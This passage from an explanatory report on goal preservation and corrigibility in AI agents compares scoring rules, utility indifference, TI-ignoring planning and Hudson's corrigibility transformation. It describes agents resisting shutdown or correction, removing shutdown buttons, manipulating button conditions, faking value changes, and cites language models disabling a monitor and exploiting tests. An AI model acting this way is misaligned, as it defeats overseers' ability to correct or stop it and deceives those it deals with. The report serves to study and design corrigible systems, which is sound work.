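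The critic answers that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still has the goal then and can see that the wall won't get painted unless she presses it. The critic adds that failing to achieve a goal isn't what makes an agent irrational. If Marian pressed the button and a storm then washed off the paint, she would have failed without being irrational. She would still have chosen badly if she left the button alone and got her blue wall only because a passing stranger painted it. Means-rationality concerns what the agent does about the means, and Marian has to act on those on the first day.

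The critic seems to be right about this case. If Marian threw away her only brush on the first day, while expecting to want it on the second, Southan and colleagues would agree that she had made a mistake. On the first day, the button matters to her as much as the brush, because the wall stays as it is if she lacks either one. The difference is that without the button, she won't mind the wall staying as it is. If she wants a blue wall, it is hard to see why that should count in favour of leaving the button alone.

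The reason Southan and colleagues give for their exception also covers cases it shouldn't. Suppose a woman wants her nephew to have her house and knows that it will go to somebody else unless she signs a will. If she doesn't sign, she will be dead and have no goals by the time her nephew is disappointed, so her failure, like Marian's, will not fall at a time when she has the goal. If this were enough to excuse Marian, the woman's wish would create no requirement to sign. One could limit the exception to goals that an agent gives up itself, but then something other than the timing of the failure would have to explain the exception.

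Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues, like the critic, that a paperclip maximiser wondering whether to preserve ecosystems instead still has its old goal to judge by. This works against Marian because she too decides while she has the old goal. It does not cover an agent that changes its goal without first deciding to. Means-rationality does not forbid such a change, but would not bring it about.

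Even if Marian made no mistake at any single moment, she could have acted irrationally over the two days. Tenenbaum argues in *Rational Powers in Action III* that whether an agent is rational over a stretch of time does not depend only on whether it is rational at each moment within it. His example is someone who intends to bake a cake but has set no exact time. There is no last moment at which he has to start, so each delay looks harmless until it is clearly too late. If Tenenbaum is right, the timing argument needs to defend its step from "there is no time at which she is irrational" to "she is not irrational". But he doesn't show that Marian is irrational. The baker wants the cake the whole time, while Marian stops wanting the wall halfway through, and a defender of the timing argument could say that a requirement spanning two days applies only to someone who has the goal on both days.

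### "The goal" and "her goal"

The paper's second objection, the goal-first objection, starts from the goal rather than the agent's record of success. Abandoning the goal of a blue wall leads to a wall that isn't blue, so abandonment is a failure by the standard of that goal, whoever has the goal by then. Southan and colleagues reply that it matters whose goal it is. As Southan put it in the discussion, Ronya fails by "the goal" but never by "her goal". Means-rationality is a demand on agents about the goals they have, so on this view failing by a goal that nobody has any more is not a failure of rationality.

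A sceptical reader in the same discussion counted no failures if Ronya keeps her goal and eats the cake, but one if she abandons the goal and declines the cake. Southan replied that the second case should not count as a failure either, but added that cake was not the best example.

The two sides agree on what will happen on Tuesday but disagree about what Ronya is supposed to be promoting. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's version of the convergence argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and considers accounts based on probability and on fit. On a simple probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. Pressing the button makes a blue wall more likely, so it promotes the goal that there be a blue wall. But it does not make Marian less likely to fail at a goal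 she has at the time. If anything, it makes her more likely to fail, because someone who keeps a goal can still fail at it.

### Three ways to score the same future

Other readers suspected that the argument was really about *myopic* agents, which look only at the present step and so lose nothing by changing their goals. Southan replied that the argument does not depend on any particular utility function. One reader, drawing on the work of Everitt and colleagues, objected that an agent that doesn't mind losing its goal must either ignore the future or score it by some function other than its current one. Southan accepted neither description, arguing that the agent could evaluate the future by its current goal and take into account that it will no longer have that goal, which would make failing at it irrelevant.

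That describes a third scoring rule, beyond the two that Everitt and colleagues compared. The analysis below is original to this report, and its numbers are invented. An agent chooses at time k, and R(S_t; Θ_k) is again the reward that its current function gives to the state at a later time t.

- *Fixed scoring* adds up R(S_t; Θ_k) over all future times, as a realistic agent does.
- *Shifting scoring* adds up R(S_t; Θ_t), so each time is scored by the function in force then, as with a hedonistic agent.
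- *Lapsing scoring* adds up w_t · R(S_t; Θ_k), where w_t is 1 while the agent still has its present function and 0 afterwards.

Suppose Marian has a 0.8 chance of finishing the wall on the second day if she presses the button. If she doesn't press it, she will wake up with the goal of leaving the wall as it is, which she is certain to achieve. Her reward function scores only the end of the second day. It could count achievements, giving 1 for success and 0 for failure, or count failures, giving 0 for success and −1 for failure.

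| Scoring rule | What counts | Press the button | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Achievements | 0.8 | 0 |
| Fixed | Failures | −0.2 | −1 |
| Shifting | Achievements | 0.8 | 1 |
| Shifting | Failures | −0.2 | 0 |
| Lapsing | Achievements | 0.8 | 0 |
| Lapsing | Failures | −0.2 | 0 |

Under fixed scoring, Marian should press the button, by a margin of 0.8, whether her function counts achievements or failures. Under shifting scoring, she should not press it, by a margin of 0.2, because the replacement goal is easier. Under lapsing scoring, the answer depends on what her function counts. If it counts achievements, she should press the button, because a blue wall is worth something to her only if she still has the goal. If it counts failures, she should let the goal go, because she can't fail at a goal she no longer has.

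Subtracting 1 from every score turns a count of achievements into a count of failures. Under fixed scoring, this lowers every option by the same amount, so the ranking cannot change. Under lapsing scoring, it lowers only the options on which the agent keeps its function, which can change the ranking. If Marian uses lapsing scoring and subtracts some number c from every score, pressing the button is worth 0.8 − c and leaving it alone is still worth 0. She should press if c is below 0.8 and not if it is above, but nothing about the wall, or about how much she wants it blue, determines c.

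Southan's treatment of Ronya corresponds to lapsing scoring with failures counted. If Ronya is certain to eat the cake, keeping the goal and dropping it both score 0, which is the tie Southan described, so dropping it is permitted. But if there is any chance that Ronya will fail to eat the cake, dropping the goal scores higher and is recommended rather than just permitted. An agent that scored its options this way would give up every goal it might fail to achieve.

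Southan and colleagues need not accept this consequence. On their account, means-rationality is a requirement that an agent either meets or violates, and an agent that does its best meets it even if it is unlucky. If we count violations instead of unachieved goals, Ronya has none whatever the chances, and there is again a tie. But a requirement of this kind only rules out options and does not rank those that remain, so an agent choosing whether to keep its reward function would need some other basis for deciding.

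Lapsing scoring that counts achievements also differs from ordinary goal preservation, because it can lead an agent to keep its function even when switching would serve its current goal better. In the version of the paperclip example where the cake-making successor produces 95 clips and a successor that keeps the old function produces 90, fixed scoring favors the switch. Lapsing scoring rates the switch at 0, because the 95 clips would arrive after the agent had stopped caring about clips.

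### What it is to have a goal

The choice between the scoring rules depends partly on what a goal is. One reader told Southan that the paper describes a goal without a desire. Someone who tells their boss that they have a goal of finishing a report, but doesn't want it finished, hardly has that goal and may be lying. On this view, a goal includes whatever leads the agent to choose the actions it expects to achieve the goal. An agent with such a mechanism that foresaw the effect of abandoning its goal would not decide to abandon it. Goal preservation would then follow from having a goal and foresight, without a separate requirement of rationality.

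Southan defines a goal more broadly, as any end that the agent intends to bring about. An agent can have such a goal without caring what happens after the goal is gone. Southan thought a broad definition was appropriate because nobody knows what a superintelligence would be like, and a definition modelled on how Gandhi cares about murder might not fit it. Southan also conceded that "timing problem" was a poor name, left over from an earlier version of the argument, and that the relation between goals and desires needed another paper.

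Much of the dispute is therefore about what it means to have a goal. Both sides should agree about what an agent will do once they know which scoring rule it follows. But the dispute isn't merely verbal, because people have some goals that depend on their continuing to want the thing and others that don't. Ronya sounds reasonable because her goal is about cake, and someone who plans to have cake tomorrow usually plans to have it only if she still feels like it. If her appetite goes, she has lost nothing, so it would be odd for her to take a pill tonight to make sure she stayed hungry. Someone who wants her children to be safe wants this whether or not she goes on wanting it, so she would have good reason to refuse a pill that made her indifferent.

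Thorstad draws a related distinction between conditional and unconditional preferences. His dog would rather eat something it finds on a walk than not eat it, but drops it when he asks. A goal can likewise depend on whether the agent still has it. The 2016 model excludes such goals because its utility functions depend only on what happens in the world. The theorem about realistic agents therefore does not cover an agent that values clips only on the condition that it still wants them.

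Marian is irrational if her goal is simply that the wall be blue, but not if her goal was only to paint it for as long as she felt like it. Means-rationality does not favour either kind of goal, so it doesn't imply that every rational agent will preserve its reward function. It does require an agent to keep its goal if the goal is unconditional and the agent sees that keeping it is necessary to achieve it.

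One participant in the discussion offered a version of the preservation argument that accepts this. Future AI systems may well judge the future by their current values, because people mostly do, current systems seem to do so to some extent, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that it applies to the agents we are likely to build, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom hoped to say something about any superintelligence.

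## When an agent's own standard recommends or permits a change

An agent that judges by its current reward function will usually, but not always, want to keep it. Omohundro described three situations in which changing the function would score well by the current one. The agent might care about the form of its function as an end in itself. Storing the function might take so much memory that a smaller one would serve the agent better. Or the agent might face opponents who can see what it values. It could then add a term that makes it want revenge even at great loss to itself, and reveal the change so that opponents who believe it are deterred from attacking.

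### Trading away part of a goal

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, develop the third situation. They list three conditions that probably cover most cases in which an agent would want to change its utility function:

1. The agent expects to do better, by its old function, if it makes the change.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
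3. Those agents can at least partly observe its function.

The journal version, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, says that the first condition is probably necessary and sufficient, but that it will probably hold only when the other two do.

Suppose that the paperclip agent has function A, which returns the number of clips divided by 100, and owns enough wire for 30 clips. A supplier offers more wire and some flour, but only to an agent that visibly values cakes as well as clips. If the agent adopts a function that counts clips and cakes equally, it will make 50 clips and 20 cakes. Switching scores 0.50 under A and keeping A scores 0.30, so the agent should switch.

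Miller and colleagues argue that the best course of action sometimes includes changing the function. They imagine a villain with a gun and a brain scanner who will shoot unless he sees the agent's utility function change. Similarly, even if making 50 clips and 20 cakes is the best thing to do by A, the agent can't just make them and keep A, because the supplier is paying for a change in what the agent values. If he only wanted the cakes, the agent could bake them as payment and keep A. The 2016 theorem about realistic agents doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the world does not react to the agent's choice of function.

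A promise to care about cakes wouldn't work either. Once the agent had the wire, it would have no reason under A to keep its word, and the supplier would know this. A reputation for honesty might help, but Miller and colleagues argue that self-modification weakens reputations. An agent that had broken its word could win back trust by changing its function, so it would have less to lose by cheating. And if everyone knows that an agent could make itself honest, its failure to do so suggests dishonesty.

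The agent would do even better if it could fake the change. With the supplier's wire and no interest in cakes, it could make 70 clips. If the supplier detects the trick and refuses to trade, the agent is back to 30. Faking beats a real change if its probability of success, p, is above 0.5, since 70p + 30(1 − p) is then greater than 50. So the agent has a reason to change its function only if the supplier is fairly good at reading it. Miller and colleagues expect agents in this position to make their values easier to check. An agent might show its code to others or submit to a program that inspects the code and reveals only the utility function.

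A change made for this kind of reason need not make the agent more pleasant to deal with. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, although two such agents would both get nothing. Honesty can also be a disadvantage. Miller and colleagues describe an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave the castle alone if they know it is strong, destroy it if they know it is weak, and raid the surrounding fields if they are unsure. An agent known to be incapable of lying would announce that its castle was strong whenever that was true, so its silence would reveal a weak one. It would lose the castle half the time, whereas an agent known to lie would lose only crops.

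### Whether the original function would approve of what follows

After the trade, the successor bargains by its own function, so its next deal may be terrible when judged by A. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that ally and agree to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree because, under the function they now share, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace are worth more than all the paperclips they would lose. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although each change looked good by the function it had at the time.

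The same could happen in the trade example. Suppose a second supplier offers materials for 100 cakes to an agent that cares only about cakes. The successor counts clips and cakes equally, so it compares 100 with 70 and accepts. Under A, the outcome is worth 0, less than the 0.30 the agent could have had by refusing the first supplier. If the original agent assigned probability r to such an offer, it would expect 50(1 − r) clips from the first trade and should accept that trade only if r is below 0.4.

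Miller and colleagues suggest that, as a safeguard, an agent changing its function can include a strong aversion to any further change that would score worse by the original. If it does this every time, each later change must score better by all its earlier functions. But the agent also wants its successor to be free to make changes that would yield more clips, while its allies want its new concern for their goals to be hard to remove.

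The agent might also hide a program that restores A after a while. The successor wouldn't want its function to change back, so it would spend resources looking for the program. Allies who suspected a hidden program would also trust the agent less. Both effects make the original switch less valuable.

Competition could push these changes much further. Miller and colleagues consider a world in which many agents with the same technology need the same scarce resources and don't coordinate to limit competition. Any agent slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies. If an agent gets more resources by giving more weight in its function to influencing others, each agent has to keep increasing that weight until almost nothing is left for its original goal. They expect a former paperclip maximiser to keep a small weight on clips because of the safeguard. The argument is informal and depends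 heavily on the assumption that agents fail to coordinate. If it is right, an agent could give up nearly all of its goal while judging every step by that goal, because refusing would mean dying and making no clips.

### Paying an agent to be indifferent

Designers may also want an agent to accept changes that bring it no advantage, when the people responsible for it ask. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists this kind of correction. It also requires the agent to preserve people's ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds new agents, so the agent must remain willing to accept changes to its goal. Two possible approaches are to make the agent uncertain about its own utility, which *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) explores, and to make it indifferent to whether its goal is changed.

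In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A very intelligent AI would try to take control of the detonator, the explosives or the person. Armstrong proposed removing the AI's motive for doing so.

Soares and colleagues study this idea with a shutdown button, while Arbital's *Utility indifference* poses the problem for a switch between any two utility functions. Suppose the paperclip agent has a button that changes its function from A to the cake function B. The agent takes one action, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and then takes another. It expects to score 0.90 by A if nobody presses the button and 0.80 by B if somebody does. An agent that simply added up these scores would try to stop people from pressing the button. If B gave twice as many points per cake, the agent would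 try to get people to press it.

*Utility indifference* removes both motives with a compensating payment. Where a is the agent's first action, its utility is

- A, if nobody presses the button;
- B + f(a), if somebody does, where f(a) = E[A | no press; a] − E[B | press; a].

Here f is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, so the agent expects 0.90 either way. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent chooses its first action only by what it expects to achieve under A if nobody presses the button. They also prove that it pursues B properly after a press, because f depends only on the first action and so can't affect the choice of the second.

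But would the agent keep the button if it were rewriting its own code, and including the button in the new version meant making one fewer clip?

| | Keep the button | Leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score by A if nobody presses | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Expected score by B if somebody presses | 0.80 | 0 |
| Payment f | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Total in either case | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The agent leaves the button out to gain a single clip, even though this would be disastrous by B, because the compensation rises to cover the whole loss. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will make this choice however small the gain by A and however large the loss by B. They consider the problem hard to fix because this compensation is central to the method. Arbital adds that the agent can ignore the damage because the compensation is recalculated, but that an agent that doesn't plan for the recalculation will disapprove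 of later selves that use a different amount.

Another failure comes from the condition "if nobody presses the button". Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent expects 10. It therefore builds the arm, as though pressing the button after tails would prevent tails. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about counterfactuals might solve this problem.

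Arbital describes a similar fault in a proposal to treat the probability of a button press as fixed, for example at 25%. If an asteroid were almost certain to hit the Earth, the agent would commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hit, and would then act as if the chance of impact had fallen to 25%.

Changing when the compensating reward is calculated doesn't give the agent a reason to keep the button either. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that gives the agent whatever reward it would expect once it has reached the point of shutdown. The agent will let people shut it down if avoiding shutdown would reduce its reward. But it would take the button apart if it could gain even slightly by using the parts for something else.

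*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) contains a more favourable result, a design that gives the agent an incentive to protect the reward function that encodes its shutdown behaviour, so that its successors will also shut down when told to. The proof that the agent meets all six of the paper's requirements depends on three formal conditions, on a world that lets the agent avoid triggering a penalty term, and on certain physical safeguards. The ordinary part of the reward function must also contain no explicit incentive to manipulate the shutdown button. The agent stays willing to shut down if the designers ensure that all of this holds.

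### Planning as if the function will not change

Before anyone presses the button, an indifferent agent behaves exactly like an agent that is certain nobody will press it. This suggests a simpler design, called ignorance, in which the agent plans as if the change won't happen. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists indifference and ignorance as separate approaches, but cites a result by Armstrong that they are equivalent in a certain sense.

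Everitt and colleagues study the second approach in their paper on reward tampering. They start from *current-reward-function optimisation*, in which the agent scores every future state by its present reward function, R(S_t; Θ_k). A *TI-considering* (time-inconsistency-considering) agent foresees how a change of function will alter its later behaviour, like the realistic agent of the 2016 model. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it will choose all its later actions by its present function, much like the ignorant agent of that model.

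Only the TI-considering agent has a reason to resist a change. Everitt and colleagues show this with a diagram of the agent's situation in which arrows run from causes to effects. For the TI-considering agent, arrows run from today's action to tomorrow's reward function, then to tomorrow's action, the resulting state, and the score that today's function gives that state. The agent can therefore improve its score by controlling tomorrow's function, and the best way to do this is to keep the function as it is. In the TI-ignoring agent's plan, tomorrow's function has no effect on tomorrow's action, so protecting or changing the function makes no difference to the score.

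Unlike the TI-considering agent, the TI-ignoring agent therefore does not try to avoid the user in the grid world of rocks and diamonds. It receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

These results assume that both agents have a reward function that is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions, and *state-based*, meaning that it scores states of the world and not reward functions. The TI-considering agent's function must also carry no information about what will happen in the world. Otherwise, the agent might alter its function to learn something from the user's reaction. Omohundro's exceptions violate the first two assumptions. If an agent cares about the form of its reward function, that function isn't state-based, and a function that takes up valuable memory or that an opponent can read isn't private. Everitt and colleagues mention that an agent without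 a private function may change it to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate, as the paperclip agent did for its supplier.

The TI-ignoring agent would misjudge that trade. It would expect to go on caring only about clips after the switch, so it would predict 70 clips but make 50. If the supplier demanded that the agent care only about cakes, a TI-considering agent would foresee that its successor would make no clips, and would refuse. The TI-ignoring agent would still predict 70 clips and accept. The openness that lets its designers correct it also makes it easy for anyone else to change its goal by offering a trade. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

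A TI-ignoring agent also has no reason to remain TI-ignoring. Like the ignorant agent, it gives the same score to every modification of itself, including a rewrite that would make it TI-considering. If someone offered it one clip's worth of wire in exchange for the rewrite, it would accept and would then resist correction. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the agent has no incentive to influence its reward function, but this does not prove that it would keep its way of planning.

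Arbital raises a related doubt about work by Orseau and Armstrong on learning algorithms that do not learn to avoid interruption. Some of these algorithms always assume they will take the best available action next, so they can't conceive of being interrupted. Arbital considers this limitation unlikely in a generally intelligent agent. A TI-ignoring agent need not have it, since the agent could know that its function will change and still plan as if it won't. But if it understood that it plans this way, it could also consider planning differently, and its own scores would give it no reason not to.

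### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) defines a goal as corrigible if the best actions under it would stay the same even if the goal were sure to survive authorised updates. An agent with such a goal therefore gains nothing by blocking an update. Hudson gives a method for turning almost any goal into a corrigible one, provided the original goal does not place value on which goal the agent has.

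The method first gives the agent a free choice, with every action, to accept or refuse updates. An agent that wanted to keep its goal would then refuse, and would not spend anything on blocking updates by other means. Next, the method replaces the agent's goal. The new reward for an action is

R_C = Q(action, refusing) + δ if the agent accepts updates, and Q(action, refusing) if it does not.

Q is the total reward the agent would expect, measured by its original goal, if it took the action, refused updates and kept pursuing that goal. The bonus δ is any positive number. The agent considers only the immediate reward, so it has no later rewards to protect, but Q still includes rewards from the distant future.

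Suppose the programmers are about to send the paperclip agent an update that would replace A with B, after which its successor would make only 5 clips. The agent could cut the communication line first, but it would lose one clip by doing so. Let δ be 0.10.

| Action | Expected score by A | New reward R_C |
|---|---|---|
| Make clips and refuse the update | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Make clips and accept it | 0.05 | 1.00 |
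| Cut the line and refuse | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Cut the line and accept | 0.89 | 0.99 |

Under A, the agent should refuse the update, or cut the line if it can't refuse. Under the new reward, it should accept the update and leave the line alone.

Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that, until the first request for an update, the agent performs as well by its original goal as before. The performance claim assumes that two agents taking the same action cause the same outcomes even if their goals differ. The supplier in the trade example violates this assumption because he treats agents according to what they value. Hudson expects violations to favour the corrigible agent, because people will probably be more willing to cooperate with it. The method also gives the agent no reason to avoid blocking updates if it loses nothing by doing so. Designers therefore have to make sure that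 the agent always loses something by interfering with the update channel.

In one experiment, Hudson trained small neural networks to cross a grid world in which a tile requested shutdown 90% of the time, unless the agent had first pressed a button to disable it. In the two versions where the tile was active, agents trained with the transformation accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs, close to the maximum possible, compared with 6% and 8% for agents trained in the standard way. Agents that were unable to refuse a request often disabled the tile instead, in 63% and 80% of runs. Agents given a large reward for shutting down should in theory have sought out requests, but they mostly refused them, so training didn't always produce the predicted behaviour.

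Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected a plan to do so. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed version of their goal, the rate fell to 1%, although they still exploited the tests about as often. The models were following a description of a goal, so this is weaker evidence about what a model trained on the transformed reward would do.

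None of these experiments tested whether an agent would keep the transformed goal if it could rewrite itself. Hudson proves that the agent has no incentive to change its goal to collect more reward. The reward arrives after the agent chooses an action but before it carries the action out, so any change comes too late to increase it. But the agent might change its goal for another reason. Suppose it could replace the transformed reward with plain A. The replacement itself wouldn't change the score, because the forecast Q already assumes that the agent's later selves will pursue A. If the simpler function freed enough memory to make one more clip, the agent would adopt it and then refuse updates. The button in the utility indifference example was vulnerable in the same way.

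Hudson's remedy is to subtract a penalty from the original goal before transforming it. The penalty applies to any action that creates a non-corrigible agent, or an agent that would go on to create non-corrigible ones. Replacing the present agent counts as creating one. The penalty is larger than any possible gain, so the agent never takes such an action. Hudson proves that this works if the designers have a complete list of these actions, but leaves defining that list to later work. For now, Hudson suggests listing actions that train a neural network on a non-corrigible goal.

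Soares and colleagues had rejected penalties of this kind in 2015, including a penalty for building new agents without shutdown buttons. They argued that a penalty leaves the agent's motive in place and gives the agent a reason to search for methods that the designers' definition doesn't cover. The paperclip agent would avoid every listed way of replacing its transformed reward with A, but it would use any unlisted way it found that yielded one more clip.

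## Comparing reward functions without relying on any one of them

An agent that uses its current reward function to compare reward functions gives the current one an advantage simply because the agent already has it. To avoid this, the agent would need a ranking that came out the same whichever function it started with. Such a ranking could use only information that favours no function in advance, and it would still have to place one function first.

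### Satisfaction and the choice of units

One apparently neutral approach is to score each successor by its own function, as the hedonistic agent does. In the paperclip example, A then scores 0.90 for its 90 clips, B scores 0.80 for its 80 cakes, and the constant function wins with 1. Excluding constant functions would not fix this, because a function that gave 0.99 to an empty workshop and 1 to a single clip would then win.

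The result is arbitrary even if the agent considers only A and B. B returns the number of cakes divided by 100. If it divided by 80 instead, all its scores would rise by a quarter, and an agent with B would make the same choices as before. But 80 cakes would now score 1, more than A's 0.90, so the agent would have a reason to give up paperclips just because the unit had changed.

The unit is arbitrary because of how utility is measured. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes the standard method, which he credits to Ramsey and to von Neumann and Morgenstern. We give the worst outcome any number a and the best outcome any larger number b. For each other outcome, we find the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The utility of the outcome is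 then (1 − p)a + pb.

The agent's choices determine p, but nothing determines a and b. So if u represents an agent's preferences, k·u + c (a *positive affine transformation* of u) represents them equally well for any positive k and any c. Comparing utilities without first agreeing on a scale is like averaging Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures.

Pettigrew thinks people's utilities nevertheless measure something real, the strength of their desires. A stronger desire leads to more hope beforehand, more disappointment if things go badly, and more willingness to take risks. If so, there may be a fact about whether one person wants something more than another does. It is less clear what such a fact would be for the paperclip agent, because the two versions of B lead to the same choices, including the same gambles, and the agent may have nothing like disappointment to distinguish them.

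### Putting functions on a common scale

People who are unsure which moral theory is true have a similar problem. They may want to weight each theory's verdict by how likely they think the theory is to be true, but first they need to compare how much is at stake according to each. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord illustrate this with average utilitarianism, which values the average level of wellbeing, and total utilitarianism, which values the sum. If we assume the two theories agree about how much is at stake in worlds containing one person, total utilitarianism will outweigh average utilitarianism in almost every real case that affects the size of the population, because our world contains billions of people. If we instead assume they agree about the stakes in worlds containing 10^100 people, average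 utilitarianism will outweigh total utilitarianism in almost all of those cases.

MacAskill and colleagues study methods that rescale each function according to how widely its scores vary. *Range normalisation* makes the distance between the best and worst scores the same for every function. *Variance normalisation* gives every function the same variance, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average, by dividing each function by its standard deviation.

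The paperclip agent could rescale A and B, score every option by both, and add the results. This would solve the problem of the constant function, which adds the same amount to every option and so can't affect the ranking. But which option wins may depend on how the agent rescales the functions. Suppose clip output and cake output each range from 0 to 100 across the workshops the agent might have run. Clip output is usually near 0 or 100, so A has a standard deviation of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cake output is usually near 50, so B's is 0.20.

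| Option | Range normalisation | Variance normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A (90 clips, 0 cakes) | 0.90 + 0 = 0.90 | 2.00 + 0 = 2.00 |
| Adopt B (5 clips, 80 cakes) | 0.05 + 0.80 = 0.85 | 0.11 + 4.00 = 4.11 |

The agent should keep A if it normalises by range and adopt B if it normalises by variance. The results differ because making 80 cakes is unusual, and variance normalisation gives more weight to a difference that is large compared with the usual variation.

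MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favour variance because they think it gives "equal say", or equal influence on our decisions, to theories we find equally likely. They imagine Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose best and worst possible outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. She gives the remaining 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Under range normalisation, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so Sophie should tell the truth, even if she gives the absolutist theory only a 0.000001% chance of being true.

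*Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a forum post, reaches a different conclusion. It tests five methods against four conditions, and only range normalisation meets them all. One of the conditions that variance normalisation fails is, roughly, that listing the same outcome twice should make no difference. A duplicate can change the average and the variance but not the best and worst scores. According to the post, though, this condition matters less if we have a way to decide how much each outcome should count.

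MacAskill and colleagues weight each option by the probability that the decision-maker, before having any evidence, gave to facing it. If the weights came from the decision-maker's current beliefs, the scale of comparison would shift with each new piece of evidence. The decision-maker might then have to choose an option while knowing that, once they had chosen it, they would wish they had chosen another.

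Range normalisation can also shift in this way. Pettigrew objects that a person who imagined ever more wonderful possibilities would reduce the value of everything they had. If the paperclip agent discovered that one of its possible workshops could have made 180 clips, its 90 clips would score only 0.50 by range. Keeping A would then total 0.50 and adopting B about 0.83, so the agent would give up paperclips because it had learned that more of them were possible.

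It is also unclear why the agent should give B any influence. MacAskill and colleagues mention the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. Sophie thinks that each of her theories might be true, whereas B is only another function that the paperclip agent could have. The same is true of the exact reverse of A, which subtracts a point for every clip. MacAskill and colleagues reject two methods partly because they give a theory and its reverse unequal influence. But a function and its reverse cancel out if they have equal influence, so if the agent included every possible function, all its options would have the same total. The agent therefore needs a standard for deciding which functions to include.

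### What coherence rules out

Perhaps the agent could avoid choosing a scale by asking only which standards are coherent. An agent with circular preferences, like the driver in Omohundro's three-city example, is vulnerable to a *money pump*, a series of trades in which it pays at every step and ends up where it started.

No utility function can represent circular preferences, because three numbers can't each be larger than the next, with the last larger than the first. An agent that always maximises a single fixed function therefore has no circular preferences. This is true whether the function is A, B, the constant function or one that rewards destroying paperclips.

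The test excludes some rankings that look neutral. Suppose an agent weights three reward functions equally and rescales each to run from 0 to 1 within each decision. When there are only two options, each function gives 1 to the option it ranks higher and 0 to the other, so adding the scores is the same as counting votes.

| Function | Best workshop | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip function | Clips | Cakes | Candles |
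| Cake function | Cakes | Candles | Clips |
| Candle function | Candles | Clips | Cakes |

The clip workshop beats the cake workshop by two votes to one, the cake workshop beats the candle workshop, and the candle workshop beats the clip workshop. MacAskill and colleagues prove that any statistical method can produce cycles like this if it rescales the functions separately for each decision. They see this as a reason, though not necessarily a decisive one, to rescale across all the decisions an agent might face.

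An agent can also be incoherent if it has one reward function but judges that another would be better to have. Pettigrew gives the example of a person who prefers to remain childless but would rather be someone who preferred having children. Ullmann-Margalit had earlier proposed something close to deferring to the higher-order preference, which here is the wish to be different. Pettigrew sees no principled reason to do this, because the person could restore coherence just as well by giving up that wish. Similarly, an agent that had A but judged B to be better could either adopt B or drop the judgement, and coherence gives it no reason to prefer one to the other.

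### Counting present and future selves

Philosophers have discussed human choices of this kind. Ullmann-Margalit wrote about "big decisions", Bykvist about prudence for people whose preferences change, and L. A. Paul about transformative experiences. In a later paper on nudges, which are small interventions that steer people's choices, Pettigrew explains that Paul calls an experience *personally transformative* if it changes our values. Paul and Sunstein had pointed out that if a nudge leads to such an experience, the person may approve of the nudge afterwards only because the experience changed their values.

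Two of Pettigrew's cases are a problem for any proposal to judge a new reward function by whether the successor would be glad to have it. Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she won't wish she had waited. Few people would think this gives her a good reason not to wait. Cheragh knows that writing a novel would raise her literary standards so much that she would regret having written it. But if she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and regret that instead, so her later self will disapprove either way.

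Pettigrew suggests that a person should decide as if on behalf of a group made up of their past, present and future selves. The person uses their current beliefs about what will happen, but values each outcome by a weighted average of the utilities that the selves in that outcome assign to it. For example, suppose Aneri is choosing between becoming a conservation officer, which she values at 5, and becoming a police officer, which she values at 3. She expects police work to make her value conformity more, and she would then value being a police officer at 10. If she gives weight α to her present self, 1 − α to her future self and nothing to her past selves, joining the police is worth 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation is worth 5, so she should join the police if α is below 5/7.

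The paperclip agent can do the same calculation, giving weight α to its present function and 1 − α to its successor's.

- Keeping A is worth 0.90, whatever α is.
- Adopting B is worth 0.05α + 0.80(1 − α), or 0.80 − 0.75α.
- Adopting the constant function is worth 1 − α.

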